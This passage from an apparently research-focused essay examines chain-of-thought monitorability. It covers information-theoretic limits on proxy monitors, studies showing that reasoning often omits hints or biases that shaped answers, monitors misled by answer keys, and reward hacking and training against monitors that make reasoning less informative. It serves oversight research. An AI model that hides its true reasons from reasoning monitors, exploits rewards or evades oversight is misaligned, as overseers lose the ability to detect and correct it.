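Anyone who downloads an open proxy's weights can run the same text through it next year and get the same number, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A closed model used as the judge can't guarantee this, because its developer can update or retire it. With a fixed proxy, a researcher can compare the reasoning of two versions of a closed model on the same questions and be sure that any change in the readings comes from the text. Other researchers can repeat the measurement and inspect the proxy, for instance by deleting one sentence from the text and checking how much the number changes.

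Few independent measurements of this kind exist. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about monitorability, meaning how well a reader can predict a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. The companies rely mainly on private tests, which outsiders find hard to replicate, and nobody can reproduce the scores without the raw reasoning text. An open proxy gives an overseer a model to read the reasoning text, but the overseer still needs the text itself, which is harder to get.

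*Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, monitors them by reading their reasoning because this needs no extra training and works on closed models. It also works while the agent is running. Davies and Bearman recount OpenAI's statement that its own reasoning monitor would probably have caught its agents' activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident if the monitor had been on. But OpenAI can give its monitor the raw reasoning text, whereas a customer's proxy would have had a summary at best.

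### The limit on any reading

Call the closed model's internal state S, its text T and the proxy's reading Z. For a given question Q, the software computes Z from Q and T and nothing else. Information theory has a general result for such chains, the data processing inequality:

I(S; Z | Q) ≤ I(S; T | Q)

I(S; T | Q) is the mutual information between state and text, or how much the text reduces the uncertainty about the state for someone who already has the question. The reading can't carry more of this information than the text does. If a summary T′ replaces the text, and the summarizer works only from the question and the text, the ceiling can only fall:

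I(S; Z | Q) ≤ I(S; T′ | Q) ≤ I(S; T | Q)

A larger proxy can't recover information that the closed model's text leaves out, and neither can a probe on the proxy's activations. Calibrating the proxy on earlier texts from the closed model helps it interpret a new text but doesn't add information to that text.

Suppose that at some point in the pencil question the closed model has settled on 8 in half of all runs. It writes "Let me check that" in 80% of the settled runs and 60% of the others, and the texts are otherwise identical. Determining whether the model has settled takes 1 bit of information, and the text provides 0.035 bits. The best rule is to guess "settled" only when the phrase appears, which is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a summarizer drops the phrase, the overseer's accuracy falls back to 50%.

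A summary may still help a weak proxy in practice, because few proxies use all the information in a text, and a small model may fail to follow a long one.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what such limits mean for monitoring. They take a property Y of the model's output, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and ask how much accuracy an ideal reader gains from having the reasoning text as well as the question:

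gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 · I(Y; T | Q))

The information here is in nats. If the text carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

When a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be present or absent, an ideal reader needs at least 0.119 bits of information about it from the text to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. Occasional hints can therefore support a useful warning, but a near-certain verdict requires text that reveals the property almost completely.

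A similar bound applies to someone who can read the closed model's activations L as well as its text. Their advantage over an ideal reader of the text alone is at most √(2 · I(Y; L | Q, T)), where the mutual information term measures how much the activations add about Y beyond Q and the text T. If the text already contains all the relevant information, the advantage is zero.

### How far the text lags behind the model

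*Reasoning Theater* measured this advantage in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. It compared three ways of predicting the writer's final answer at successive points in the reasoning: using a probe on the writer's activations, forcing the writer to answer at that point, and asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question and the text so far. The probe had to weigh the activations of all the tokens up to that point, because probes on single tokens performed near chance.

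The probe showed the same split between easy and hard questions as the forced answers. On the MMLU questions, it predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, while Gemini reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was only slightly ahead of Gemini early on. The main measure is the average difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose. A value of 0 means that the text revealed the answer as fast as the activations came to contain it.

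| Writer | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the difference almost disappears on hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b it only halves, so hard questions don't guarantee that the text keeps up.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the larger the model, the earlier a probe could predict its answer to an MMLU question. As closed models improve, more questions probably become easy for them, and the text will lag on those questions too.

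One MMLU question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% from the first step. In the text, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

The comparison measures what the text revealed, which is less than what a proxy could guess. Gemini could reply "N/A" when the text didn't point to an answer, which discouraged it from using its own knowledge. A proxy that measures EAT has no such restriction and may favour the right option on an easy question from the start. So the lag may matter little to a customer who only wants to stop needless reasoning, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the doubts in the text are real.

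A phrase like "wait" is some evidence of uncertainty, though weak evidence when it appears once. Gemini marked about 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on MMLU as backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization in texts where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the other texts. *Reasoning Theater* found that such phrases did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

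### Judging whether an answer is right

The limit on S doesn't stop a proxy from judging correctness, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on the state of the model that wrote it. If the closed model answers "6 euros", any proxy that can do the sum can mark the answer wrong without knowing what went wrong inside the model. The question already determines the right price, so the proxy adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it does the computation that makes the information usable. Anwar and colleagues draw the same distinction and note that computation can increase usable information but not mathematical information.

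How well an overseer can detect errors in a model's text on hard problems depends on the monitor. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for numbered solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Any customer can get such solutions, though they may differ from the model's hidden reasoning. Physicists and language models checked the 237 solutions and located the first false step in the 107 that had one. Eight monitors, from the open Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5 and including Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, then judged whether a solution contained an error.

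Without the correct answer, the monitors had an average balanced accuracy of 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing gives 0.5. With the correct answer, the average rose to 0.796, but the monitors got better at catching errors only in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where they caught about 30 percentage points more. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step, they caught slightly fewer than before, a difference within the range of chance.

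Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false answer keys, and the results showed that most of the monitors' apparent skill came from comparing each solution's final answer with the key. When the false key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of these solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. When it contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged was 58 points higher, and the monitors usually blamed a step in the middle of the argument.

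A proxy that can solve a problem may use its own answer much like an answer key. It should be good at catching wrong answers but poor at catching bad arguments for correct answers.

A stronger model can misjudge a weaker model's analysis even when it is given the right answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models grade a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The graders received the code, the DeepSeek model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. They chose the right grade out of three 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across analyses by three open models, they graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

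In one case, the DeepSeek model argued that a hidden end-of-text character would make a program underestimate a string's length and then copy too much of it. The measuring and copying functions all stop at that same character, so the overflow the model described can't happen. All the graders accepted the argument. Two people with the same information agreed with each other much more closely than the graders agreed with either of them, so the material was sufficient for a competent reader to judge.

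### Reasons that the text leaves out

Researchers test whether reasoning text discloses what influenced a model's answer by planting a hint in the question. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When a model had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, its reasoning acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Young, who repeated the hint test on twelve open models, reports these figures from Chen's study in *Lie to Me* (2026).

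Young's hints all pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
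| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Models disclosed rule-breaking more often than social pressure, which is mildly reassuring for an overseer looking for cheating.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Judging the same twelve models' texts a second way gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. A single number therefore can't describe a model's faithfulness, or how far its reasoning text reflects what produced the answer.

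Customers of closed models may learn less than these figures suggest. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which seems too strong, since there is little reason to discuss a hint in a short answer. But a customer who receives only the answer usually won't see the hint mentioned, and no one has tested whether a company's summary of the reasoning would include it.

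Reasoning text can also reveal that a model used a hint, even if the text never mentions it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to rely on hints and compared readers of their reasoning with probes on their activations. In mathematics, reading the text could work as well as the probe, because a model that took its answer from the hint often wrote working that led to a different answer. In the pencil example, that might be a calculation ending in 7 followed by the answer 8. On common-sense questions, many explanations fit the same answer, so there were fewer such mismatches and reading the text helped less.

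An outsider who suspects an influence can test for it without reading any reasoning. They can send the model the pencil question 100 times with an answer key of 6 euros and 100 times without one. If the model answers 6 in 40 of the runs with the key and in only one of the runs without it, the key clearly affects its answer. This test takes 200 requests and works on any closed model. It can't reveal an influence that nobody thought to vary, and because it measures a rate over many runs, it can't explain any single answer.

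### Whether hard tasks force the reasoning into the text

The best argument for reading reasoning text is that models can't do hard tasks without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models at the time. Within one step, information in a Transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To use a late result as the starting point for further work, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back in. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which works as the model's working memory. People can usually understand this text because models learn from human writing.

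Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud on hard tasks from its propensity to do so. A model may write down its reasons for an easy task out of habit, which can help a monitor, but training could remove the habit. They also concede that some relevant reasoning may stay hidden even on hard tasks, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

Later measurements support the basic claim. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models with swapped reasoning texts stayed accurate on small arithmetic problems, and their accuracy collapsed only on large ones. The same paper cites an experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025), in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often a model's answer depended on a given written step. For general-purpose models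 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary on sentiment and school arithmetic tasks, which they can presumably do without writing out the steps. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, the figure was 74 to 88% on five of six tasks.

But a text that is necessary for the answer may still omit a reason for it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, showed this with diagnoses of thyroid disease. They sampled a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters many times with a patient's full record, then again with one item removed, and calculated

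R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

where each p is the share of correct diagnoses. If the model is right in 50% of runs with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, then R is 0.2, and the patient's sex must have contributed to at least 20% of the correct diagnoses.

To make sure the reasoning was necessary, the analysis included only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Among the cases with a clear effect, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either as a reason.

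Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine field seems to have worked through the reasoning, perhaps by shifting it slightly at many points, without being stated in the text. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model could instead have added the item at the end, in a single step that needed no writing. They left the earlier reasoning as it was and inserted the item only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

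These results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues. Their models probably had to reason at length about what the monitor was looking for, whereas a model can lean slightly towards the diagnosis that is more common in women without a long argument. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become a reliable guide to a property when that property needs many consecutive steps of its own, which may well be true of a planned break-in but may not be true of a bias in hiring or diagnosis. Their experiments covered harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. An outsider could run the with-and-without comparison on a closed model, but couldn't confirm that the reasoning was necessary if the model doesn't let users turn it off.

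Anwar and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically. If a model needs its reasoning text, the text must carry information about the output. Without such information, no monitor could gain anything from the text. But the information may not be about the property the overseer cares about.

The share of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and can complete many more tasks without any reasoning text. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. These changes reduce how much anyone, including the developers, can learn from the text.

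### Weaker readers of stronger models

A customer's proxy is usually weaker than the closed model, so it matters how much more a better monitor would catch. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's shortfall into an information gap, which is large when the monitor misjudges what the monitored model will do next, and an elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it could see it. A small proxy is likely to be worse on both. Today's models rarely use coded language, so Anwar and colleagues expect most failures to be errors of judgement by the monitor.

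A stronger monitor can help only if the text contains the evidence. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned to exploit badly designed rewards. Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with the much newer gpt-5.6-luna as the monitor raised two detection scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12. The newer monitor helped most with programming, where the reasoning often included a draft that a capable monitor could check. It didn't help detect judges that favoured particular models, because the preference rarely appeared in their reasoning.

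In another task with a word limit, the models wrote up to three times the limit, though their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. A word counter would catch every case. An overseer should compare any monitor that reads reasoning text with a check on the output alone, since the output is often easier to get and harder to misrepresent.

Readable reasoning text can still leave out what matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility separately from coverage, which is how completely the text explains the route to the answer. Anwar and colleagues applied both scores, from 0 to 4, to a 7-billion-parameter model that translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The model's reward depended only on whether its translation compiled, so even a meaningless statement could earn it. By the end of training, the model's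 reasoning scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.98 for coverage, and a monitor's accuracy had dropped sharply. This happened even though the training never penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that training against a monitor can make reasoning text even less informative.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for short reasoning can also remove details that a monitor needs, and that its training method restored much of what was lost. Anwar and colleagues kept reasoning informative by rewarding texts that made the output easier to predict. Only the developer can apply either method to a closed model. An outsider can choose a better proxy but can't restore details that the closed model left out of its reasoning text.

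*Thinking Out Loud* cites a more worrying result from research on weak supervisors, in which strong models misbehaved in areas the supervisor couldn't evaluate, and did so more as the gap in ability grew. A proxy that performs well on today's closed model may therefore do worse on its successor, so users should retest the proxy after every upgrade to the closed model.

### What an outside auditor can claim

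A monitor's success doesn't show that the text is faithful. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which answers in a balanced set of 22 had been changed by a false expert endorsement, and it classified all of them correctly. But the changed answers all matched the endorsed option and the others were all correct, so a rule that ignored the reasoning could also have scored 22 out of 22. Seven tests on the answering model's activations failed to locate where the endorsement took effect, leaving open whether the reasoning reflected the computation.

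A monitor's failure doesn't show that the text is unfaithful. The graders who accepted the impossible overflow had enough information to judge it correctly but got it wrong. Li and colleagues therefore propose that anyone making a claim about oversight specify which property it concerns, what kind of text or activations the evidence came from, and which links between model, text, output and monitor have been tested.

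An auditor with a proxy can test the link between the reasoning text and the verdict without the developer's help. With several hundred refund decisions whose outcomes are known, they can report how many wrong decisions the proxy catches and how many false alarms it raises on similar ones. With labelled questions and forced answers, they can report how often early stopping loses a correct answer. Claims about what the closed model intended, or how confident it was internally, would need evidence from its activations, which only the developer can provide.

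The developer can nearly always see more than an outside overseer, since it can read the raw text and the activations. The argument for an outside check is that the developer also chooses what to publish, and its own monitors can fail or be switched off. Wider access to reasoning text would make such checks stronger, but Korbak and colleagues warn that if users can read the raw text, companies will come under pressure to train it to look safe in order to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. They do not recommend for or against showing it.
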